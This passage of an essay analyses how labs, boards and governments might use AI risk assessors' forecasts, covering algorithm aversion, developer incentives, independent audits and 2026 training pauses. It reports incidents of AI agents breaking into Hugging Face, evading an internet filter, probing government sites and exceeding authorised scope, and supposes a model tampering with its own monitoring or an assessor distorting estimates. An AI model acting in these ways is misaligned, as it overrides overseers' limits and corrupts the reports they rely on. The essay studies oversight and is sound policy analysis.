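The two sets of results are compatible because Logg and colleagues gave advice before anyone had seen the algorithm make a mistake. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had seen no results either preferred the model or were about evenly split. People's choices also depended on the alternative to the algorithm. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

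Given these findings, people may trust an AI assessor more than they have reason to before it has a track record. Once it has one, some of its forecasts will look wrong even if it is perfectly calibrated, and a director who counts these as mistakes may abandon a good forecaster. Publishing human forecasts alongside the assessor's might not help much, since people in the experiments who saw both still became less willing to use the model.

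A later paper by the same team, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), suggests that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A laboratory could let its board adjust the assessor's estimate by up to one percentage point. But if the estimate is 4.5% and the threshold for pausing is 4%, an adjustment of that size is enough to cancel the pause. The board should at least have to record its adjustments, so others can later check whether they improved the forecasts.

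### Professionals who keep their own opinion

Laboratory directors probably resemble the professionals in Logg and colleagues' last experiment more than they resemble the general public. The researchers compared 70 professionals who worked in US national security with 301 people recruited online. Both groups forecast Tesla's deliveries, sanctions over cyberattacks and the start of Brexit, among other tasks. The online participants gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals heavily discounted all advice, so they forecast less accurately than the online participants when the advice had that label. The accuracy comparison is less reliable than the finding that the professionals discounted advice, because it rests on only three events, and the sanctions happened even though the advice put their chance at 12%.

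In recent experiments, people also accepted AI advice only partly. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 81% of participants changed their pension portfolios after an AI recommendation. Most moved in the recommended direction, but they still gave their first choice considerable weight and often made changes the AI hadn't suggested. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts about a municipal task and revised them after receiving advice. When two AI systems advised them, they gave their own first judgement about a third of the weight.

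A decision-maker who only partly believes an AI's risk estimate may continue scaling even when that estimate is high enough to justify a pause. Suppose a director thinks a training run has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, an AI assessor estimates 5%, and the laboratory should pause above 4%. If the director gives the assessor's estimate a weight of 0.45 and her own 0.55, her new estimate is 2.8% and she continues. The assessor's estimate would have to exceed about 7.7% to raise hers above 4%.

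This gives an assessor, or the team that presents its results, a reason to exaggerate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* tested a mild version of this, in which researchers shifted advice to offset the error in another AI's recommendation. The shift reduced the average error in people's final forecasts but didn't eliminate it, partly because the correction assumed people would put no weight on their own first judgement. Doing the same with risk estimates would be a mistake, because an assessor that reports 10% when it believes 5% is no longer calibrated, and directors who discover this will discount its next estimate even more. It would be better to ask the director what supports her 1%.

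People can also accept advice selectively. *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making*, a study of algorithmic advice to officials, found that participants overrode the advice when other evidence contradicted it, but selectively followed advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. Overriding advice because of contrary evidence is useful in a risk assessment, but the selective following suggests that a director who already wants to continue scaling may accept a reassuring estimate without much scrutiny and demand proof of an alarming one.

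People may also respond differently to AI advice when they have to live with the decision. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a summary of a meta-analysis, distinguishes bystanders who evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. It reports a strong preference for human advice, or "human superiority effect", among those making the decision. Directors who praise an AI assessor in a demonstration may therefore still prefer a human adviser when billions of dollars depend on the answer.

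### What 272 experts said, and what readers could do with it

Human experts also have trouble getting their estimates used. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts anonymously give ratings and reasons, see their peers' responses, and can revise their ratings over several rounds. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable.

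In July 2026, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* introduced the result as a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions. That overstates the result, because a catastrophe in the survey could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable intangible harm, such as the collapse of democracy. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count. The 18 probabilities also can't simply be added together, because the catastrophes may overlap or share causes.

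The published figures are averages, which can hide disagreement. If two experts in ten said 90% and the other eight said 4%, the average would be 21.2%. The experts also rated only the risks in their own field, and people who choose to study a danger may be more worried about it than others. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but this is partly because they defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths instead of one million.

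Even readers who accepted the 21.5% estimate would not know what to do about it. Sarma and colleagues write that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because a forecast often doesn't show how a decision would change the outcome. The survey partly addresses this problem. When experts assumed "pragmatic mitigations", their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately described these measures only briefly, so each expert may have imagined different policies. A director can't learn from the survey whether a six-month pause would reduce the risk more than better security would.

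Sarma and colleagues recommend tying forecasts to specific choices. An AI assessor could do this for every option a board is considering, though AI systems have been weaker at such conditional forecasts.

### When the disagreement comes from priors

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether argument can bring estimates of AI risk closer together. In its 2022 persuasion tournament, superforecasters and specialists spent months making forecasts, explaining them and trying to convince one another. The specialists ended with a median estimate of about 3% for human extinction from AI this century, and the superforecasters with about 0.4%. The institute then ran an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find the source of their disagreement. One group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by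 2100 at 20%, while the other, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other.

These were capable people who had time to read each other's arguments, so missing information is unlikely to explain most of the gap. They started from different priors, the probabilities that people hold before they consider a new piece of evidence. Bayes' rule shows why this makes agreement difficult:

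new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the danger is real / chance of the evidence if it isn't)

The worried group's 20% is equivalent to odds of 1 to 4, and the sceptical group's 0.12% to odds of about 1 to 830. Suppose both groups see evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The worried group should move to 71% and the sceptical group to about 1.2%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70. To bring the sceptics up to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if the danger were real as if it were not.

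An AI forecast would not easily provide such evidence. Suppose an AI system reads everything the two groups read and answers 10%. If it learned from text by worried people, or its developer trained it to sound moderate, it might well give that answer even if the danger were tiny. Its answer would then be one more opinion about the same arguments. A good record on elections and oil prices would make the answer somewhat more informative, but superforecasters have such records too, and those did not persuade the specialists.

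The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change people's minds. They expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point. An assessor that already knew the answer would therefore leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

An AI assessor is more likely to persuade people when it has facts they lack. An assessor inside a laboratory might discover that a new model has tampered with its own monitoring, which people could not have learned by debating. This would not guarantee agreement, since Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training in the same organisation often draw very different conclusions from the same data. But a laboratory rarely has to settle the chance of extinction by 2100 before it acts. If the assessor can show that a model has a 30% chance of breaking into another company's systems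 within three months, a director who puts the chance of extinction at 0.12% still has good reason to stop.

### Being persuaded is weak evidence

An AI might persuade decision-makers by argument even if its track record doesn't convince them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026 preprint) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. People may also be too ready to trust an estimate because it comes from an AI. *When machines seem more credible than humans* (Euro Security, 2026) reports a study in which users rated AI answers as more credible than human answers with identical content.

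A director should be careful about treating her own change of mind as evidence. Suppose an AI can convince 80% of listeners of a true claim and 70% of listeners of a false one. If she began at 50%, being convinced should raise her estimate only to about 53%. If the AI could convince just 20% of listeners of a false claim, being convinced should raise it to 80%. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the AI persuades people of falsehoods, and a listener can't tell this from how convincing the argument feels.

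Testers could measure how often an AI persuades people of wrong answers. They could take questions whose answers they know but the listeners don't, have the AI argue for a randomly chosen answer, and count how often it convinces the listeners of a wrong one. Laboratories should run this test on the people who will receive the assessor's reports. If the AI often succeeds with wrong answers, it should report only a probability and its supporting evidence, and a person or a different AI should present the opposing case. Directors would then be unable to question the assessor freely, which is a good way to understand an estimate. But an AI that persuasive could also talk them into continuing to scale, and a company could use it to persuade a regulator.

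### Rivals, politicians and foreign governments

A company has reason to distrust a warning from a competitor's AI. If Anthropic announced that OpenAI's next training run was too dangerous by Claude's estimate, OpenAI would wonder whether the warning reflected the run's risk or Anthropic's interest in slowing a competitor. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. An independent body could run several developers' models on the same confidential files, as Abaluck proposes. If a company's own model also rated the run as too dangerous, the company would have to explain that result if it still rejected the warning. It would still have a commercial motive to reject it.

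Politicians usually see neither the files nor the forecasting record. In July 2026, Semafor reported that President Donald Trump had suggested further controls on AI might be possible after an OpenAI model went rogue and industry leaders joined calls for a pause. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, had signed a petition for tools to buy time. Semafor also mentioned the survey of 272 experts, but linked Trump's remarks to the incident and the industry's appeals. One report can't establish why Trump made the remarks, and suggesting controls is far from imposing them. Still, politicians can use an actual break-in and warnings from people with something to lose more easily than they can use a probability.

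Giving officials more experience with AI may not make them trust an AI assessor. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 workers received tasks from either a human or an AI manager. Weeks later, the experience had made little difference to their views on using AI in government decisions, whereas factual information could change views significantly. *In Praise of Computation* found that people split about equally when choosing between a human decision-maker and an algorithm. Many shifted towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not. If officials respond similarly, a clear account of how the assessor works and how well it has performed would help more than a chance to try it, though some would remain unconvinced.

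Foreign governments would be the hardest decision-makers to convince. If an American AI advised China to stop a training run, Chinese officials could reasonably distrust its training, its instructions or how its evidence was selected. American officials would have the same suspicions about a Chinese system. Each government could run its own model on evidence that both had agreed to share, and matching estimates would be more credible than either one alone. But the most convincing evidence, such as a working attack on widely used software, may also be the most dangerous to hand over. A demonstration could avoid some of this danger. Chinese officials could bring a computer they had secured themselves, watch the model break into it, and leave without a copy of the attack.

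### Evidence or deference

One view is that nobody should have to take an AI's word for anything important, so the AI assessor should supply findings that an outside expert can reproduce, such as a working attack. This protects against a dishonest assessor. It also gets around algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, because the expert can confirm that the attack works whatever the assessor got wrong before.

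But this kind of demonstration can't support a reassuring estimate, or show a board whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 3%. Someone can also accept the demonstration but deny that what it shows will lead to catastrophe, and the argument then depends on prior beliefs again.

The alternative is to build a long public record until people defer to the assessor, as they do with weather forecasts. Logg and colleagues suggest that most people are comfortable with meteorological models because these have been widely used for decades. Few people who rely on forecasts could check the physics. Deference would let a laboratory act on a warning before anyone had found a reproducible flaw, which could matter a great deal if AI progress were very fast.

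Weather forecasters, however, can check their forecasts every day, while catastrophes are too rare for an AI assessor to build much of a track record. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a new assessor's track record would come from an older model. Weather services replace their models too and keep the public's trust, but they can check each new model against thousands of past days. An AI assessor's developer could run this check only on smaller events, not on the disasters that would justify the longest pauses.

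How far a laboratory should defer to an AI assessor should depend on what the laboratory would lose by doing so. If an assessor with a good record on smaller incidents estimates that the risk is high, the laboratory can reasonably pause a training run for two weeks, even if nobody yet understands why the estimate is high. The assessor and outside experts can use the time to look for evidence that others can check. A pause of a year, or one that competitors and foreign governments must join, should require such evidence or a prior agreement to act without it. That agreement is easier to reach before anyone knows the estimate, when directors and politicians can discuss what would change their minds without defending a decision they have already made.

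## When the estimate conflicts with the developer's interests

A developer that has agreed to act on an AI assessor's estimate may regret the agreement once it sees the estimate. The developer bears most of the cost of a pause, but other people would bear most of the harm from a disaster. In the earlier training-run example, a pause that costs 2 and halves the risk of losing 100 is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 4%. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss, its own threshold rises to 2 / (0.1 × 100 × 0.5), or 40%. Between 4% and 40%, a pause would benefit society but not the developer. The developer therefore has a reason to want any estimate in that range to be lower, and it can often get a lower one without lying.

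### Before anyone sees the number

A developer can bias the risk estimate through its choice of assessor. Suppose the true risk is 4% and five candidate assessors make independent errors, typically by a factor of three in either direction. If the developer tries all five and keeps the most reassuring one, its estimate will usually be about 1.1%. The staff may sincerely believe they picked the assessor with the fewest false alarms. Retraining a single assessor whenever someone complains about a needless alarm could have a similar effect.

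The developer also controls what the assessor sees. METR's work at Anthropic shows how much this can matter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. For a separate study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, METR got far more, including scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and about 15 staff interviews, though Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. thezvi quotes METR's admission that its view of what might slow further progress changed several times as more detailed information arrived. An assessor that received only the first batch might have given a different answer without knowing that anything was missing. Abaluck's penalties for concealment would deter a laboratory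 from hiding files, but not from skipping tests that might give unwelcome results.

The wording of the question can matter as much as the evidence. Anthropic has treated a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a warning threshold. In its August 2026 public report, it said AI had sped up progress considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. The central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97.

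The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't false, but "we can't tell" would have been more accurate than "no". METR thought the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

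A better rule would use the probability of having crossed the threshold instead of the best guess. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is above the threshold of 2. A rule that requires a response at a 20% chance of crossing would therefore trigger one, whereas a rule that requires the best guess to reach 2 would not.

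Finally, the developer can withhold the result or the evidence for it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages on the acceleration, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions and to tell readers about the redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious argument, because a guide to faster AI research would add to the danger that METR describes, but it only justifies keeping the evidence from competitors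 and the public. thezvi suggests that Congress should demand the full report, which would let somebody outside the company check the reasoning without giving it to rivals.

### Moving the threshold

A developer can also keep the estimate but change how it plans to respond. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

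There is a reasonable case for this change, since a pause by one company achieves less if its rivals carry on. But Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a lead that it considers significant. The change also makes an assessor's job harder, because finding that Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate is no longer enough to require a pause. Someone also has to show that Anthropic is well ahead.

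Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic had reason to rethink its approach to research automation, because METR (2026) had concluded in May that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion on that subject. But when a company changes a threshold and reports its results against the new one in the same document, outsiders can't easily tell whether it made the change because the new threshold is better or because it is more convenient. The company could make this clear by reporting its results against both thresholds for one round.

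Developers also try to influence the thresholds that governments set. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a draft bill that Anthropic promoted in Congress and Politico revealed in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. If an assessor estimated a 5% chance of disaster within a year, that risk might not count as imminent.

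In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed a much stronger measure. According to Mynavi News, it would let authorities block a model's training or internal use, as well as its release, if the model reached a certain level of ability without matching safeguards. Tech Trenches considers the leaked draft a better guide to what Anthropic really wants. That may be right, but the company could also have changed its position in the six weeks between the draft and the essay.

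### The pauses of 2026

Despite these incentives, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

In September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for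 release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) from November 2026 to January 2027. Sky TG24's *Anthropic, ecco le cinque regole per un'IA più sicura secondo Amodei* (2026) reports that Amodei explained the company had recently decided the next generation would need a higher standard of alignment and security than the company then had. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until the company gets better at detecting misuse.

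| What the company stopped | What prompted it | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos, February to June | Tests of the model's hacking ability | A large part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account |
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning, for two weeks in the summer | The Hugging Face incident | Two weeks of that training |
| OpenAI: work with tools on its most capable models, from September | An agent that evaded an internet filter | Not disclosed |
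| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra in October | Internal tests and researchers' concerns | Revenue from the release |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, November to January | A judgement about the standards the next model needs | At least six weeks |

Most of these decisions followed an incident or a test. Only Anthropic's pretraining delay resembles a response to a forecast, because it concerned a model that didn't exist yet. People made that judgement, and neither company has attributed any of these pauses to an AI assessor's estimate. The delay still sets a useful precedent, because Anthropic acted without waiting for an incident.

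These pauses may show that developers will make real sacrifices for safety. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" given how close the leading companies are, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches replies that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough.

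This criticism is mostly right, but there is some outside evidence that the delay is real. On 26 October, Anthropic told investors in its stock market listing prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show how costly investors thought the delay was.

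The timing of Anthropic's warnings is weaker evidence against the company. Tech Trenches argues that every warning in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event, though it admits it can't prove anyone planned this. If such events happen about once a month, a random date has roughly a two-thirds chance of falling within ten days of one.

The pauses show that developers will give up weeks, and occasionally months, when their own management thinks this is necessary. A serious warning might require much more. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Six weeks is 6% to 12% of that time.

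These pauses also covered only part of each company's work. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and new versions of Fable and Mythos in November. No outsider's estimate is publicly known to have led a company to stop work that its management wanted to continue. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It could make that promise easier to check by naming the tests its security must pass and letting an outside team run them.

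### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Other industries have had the same problem with assessors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many industrial plants there had to have a regular pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The trial covered 473 plants. About half kept this system. For the others, the researchers made three changes:

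- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the difference came from the auditors' incentives and not just from which auditors each plant got.

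The people who select, instruct and maintain an AI assessor have salaries and contracts to protect, even though the assessor itself earns no fees. Random assignment would also work well for AI assessors. If a regulator drew the assessor and its instructions at random from an approved pool, a developer couldn't try five combinations and keep the most reassuring. All developers could also pay into a central fund that covered the computing power and staff.

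Back-checks carry over less well to AI risk estimates. A second team could repeat the tests and confirm the facts behind an estimate, but it couldn't measure a 4% chance of catastrophe the way an engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions the next day. The Gujarat auditors also took many readings, so frequent cheating was risky. If engineers recheck 20% of readings, an auditor who falsifies ten of them has an 89% chance of getting caught. At the same recheck rate, an AI assessor that distorts only the one estimate that matters would have a 20% chance of getting caught, even if the checkers could tell that the estimate was wrong.

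The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show which mattered most. It also took place under a regulator that could penalise plants for breaking the limits. Honest reports about AI would have less effect if regulators lacked similar powers. In early December 2026, Amodei's plan to let American authorities block dangerous training was still a proposal.

### Embedded evaluators and the access they get

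An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. In September, Amodei promised evaluators permanent access equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish without the company's editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The following month, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems.

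The October terms are slightly narrower than the September promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the access as "broadly comparable" to that of the internal teams. METR doesn't need approval to publish, but Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. Those architecture details could matter in a risk assessment, for instance if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to read. METR can publicly explain what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

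thezvi concludes that the commitment "has not entirely survived contact with reality", because the companies have intellectual property to protect. That is fair, but the new terms are still much better than METR had before. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it made no redactions, and it could remove anything it liked from the acceleration study. McCandlish says that study was separate from the embedded programme, so its heavy redactions don't show how the new terms will work.

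The arrangement goes about halfway towards the reforms tested in the Gujarat trial. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also rules out evaluators that hold equity in the company they assess. But Anthropic chose METR and set the terms itself. Anthropic also has two lower tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need its permission to publish.

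Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs makes this objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and he expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. If each of the six read 50 transcripts each working day and did nothing else, they would get through 1.5% of the roughly 100,000 that Anthropic's monitoring system flags each week.

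An AI assessor could help METR's evaluators review far more material, provided METR chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided which transcripts it saw. If the evaluators relied on Anthropic's own summaries, they would again see only what the company had selected.

Embedded evaluators could also answer the complaint that nobody can verify a pause. They could confirm when pretraining starts and check records to see which research projects used a new model during Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. These checks would take little time and reveal no trade secrets.

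### Audited reports, publication and whistleblowers

Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model, starts using it internally, or releases it. Companies would have to disclose serious incidents, and government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out tests and audits. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. His argument can be right even though his own company, Anthropic, had weakened one of its commitments nine months earlier.

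thezvi, whose real name is Zvi Mowshowitz, supports independent audits but doubts that anyone can specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, and kept its own policy alongside it. He expects companies to file one document for the law and use another "for real" when it suits them. At best, he thinks, outsiders would notice when a company ignored the spirit of the exercise.

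METR's experience suggests that noticing problems in a report is quite valuable. By comparing Anthropic's public report with the private version and the underlying data, METR found that the public report understated the acceleration. An auditor who saw only the public report would probably have missed this. Numerical forecasts, such as a 2% chance of a serious security incident within six months, would also make reports harder to game, because people could check the forecasts over several reports. Noticing problems is still less useful when the auditor has no power, since a company can publish a poor report, accept the criticism and carry on.

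Mandatory publication would stop a developer from hiding an unfavorable estimate, but a badly designed rule could lead it to avoid asking for one. If a developer must publish every estimate but can choose when to obtain one, it will run the assessor less often when it expects bad news. A fixed schedule avoids this by requiring an assessment before every large training run and every release. The regulator and the developer would receive the full estimate at the same time, so the public version could omit details that would help a competitor or an attacker.

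The remaining safeguard is that an employee may speak up. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Nolan reports that several Anthropic employees who stayed, including the safety lead Evan Hubinger, supported his post. Such public dissent is easier when the facts are already widely known. Someone who reveals a confidential estimate risks being fired and sued, so legal protection matters more. SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR, which gives them a safer route than the press.

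Using an AI assessor could weaken this safeguard, because fewer people would know if management suppressed an estimate. If ten people work on a risk estimate and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting its suppression, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. If an AI produces the estimate and only two people see it, the chance falls to 19%. Sending the estimate directly to an outside body would make up for the loss of potential witnesses.

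### Assessors that exaggerate

Regulators, rivals and safety groups may want an assessor that overstates the risk. The public will blame a regulator for a disaster it allowed, but probably not for a medicine that arrived a year late because of a pause. In the training-run example, a regulator that bears the full loss from a disaster but only a tenth of the loss from a pause would want to pause when the risk of disaster is above 0.4%, instead of 4%. A rival gains whenever a competitor stops. A safety group that has spent years warning of catastrophe may find a high estimate more plausible and question it less.

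Some critics see this danger in Amodei's plan. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never mentions aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks the rules would let established companies keep out newcomers. Tech Trenches similarly argues that Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion, can easily afford government tests and waiting periods that would be a heavy burden for a smaller company trying to catch up. A leading developer could therefore benefit from alarming estimates if they led to rules that hurt its competitors more.

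These are good reasons to restrict the regulator's discretion, but weak reasons to leave the decision to the developer, whose bias is at least as strong. According to Mynavi News, Amodei's proposal would require authorities to follow clear procedures before blocking a model. A company should also have the right to see the evidence against it and appeal to someone who didn't choose the assessor.

Exaggerating risk does harm even when it serves a good cause. An assessor that raises an alarm about every training run is as uninformative as one that never does. Exaggeration is also harder to detect than understatement, because when a warning leads to a pause, nobody can check whether the warning was right. The assessor's forecasts of minor incidents may still reveal that it exaggerates.

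The Gujarat reforms work against bias in either direction because they reward accuracy rather than any particular verdict. Regulators could go further and use three assessors. The developer would choose one, the regulator another, and an independent body would draw the third at random from an approved pool. If their estimates were 0.5%, 20% and 4%, the median would be 4%, and neither side could change it by choosing a more extreme assessor. The method is less reliable when the random assessor is far off. If its estimate were 0.3%, the median would be 0.5%, the estimate from the developer's chosen assessor. With estimates as far apart as 0.5% and 20%, people would need to look at the evidence behind each before relying on the median.
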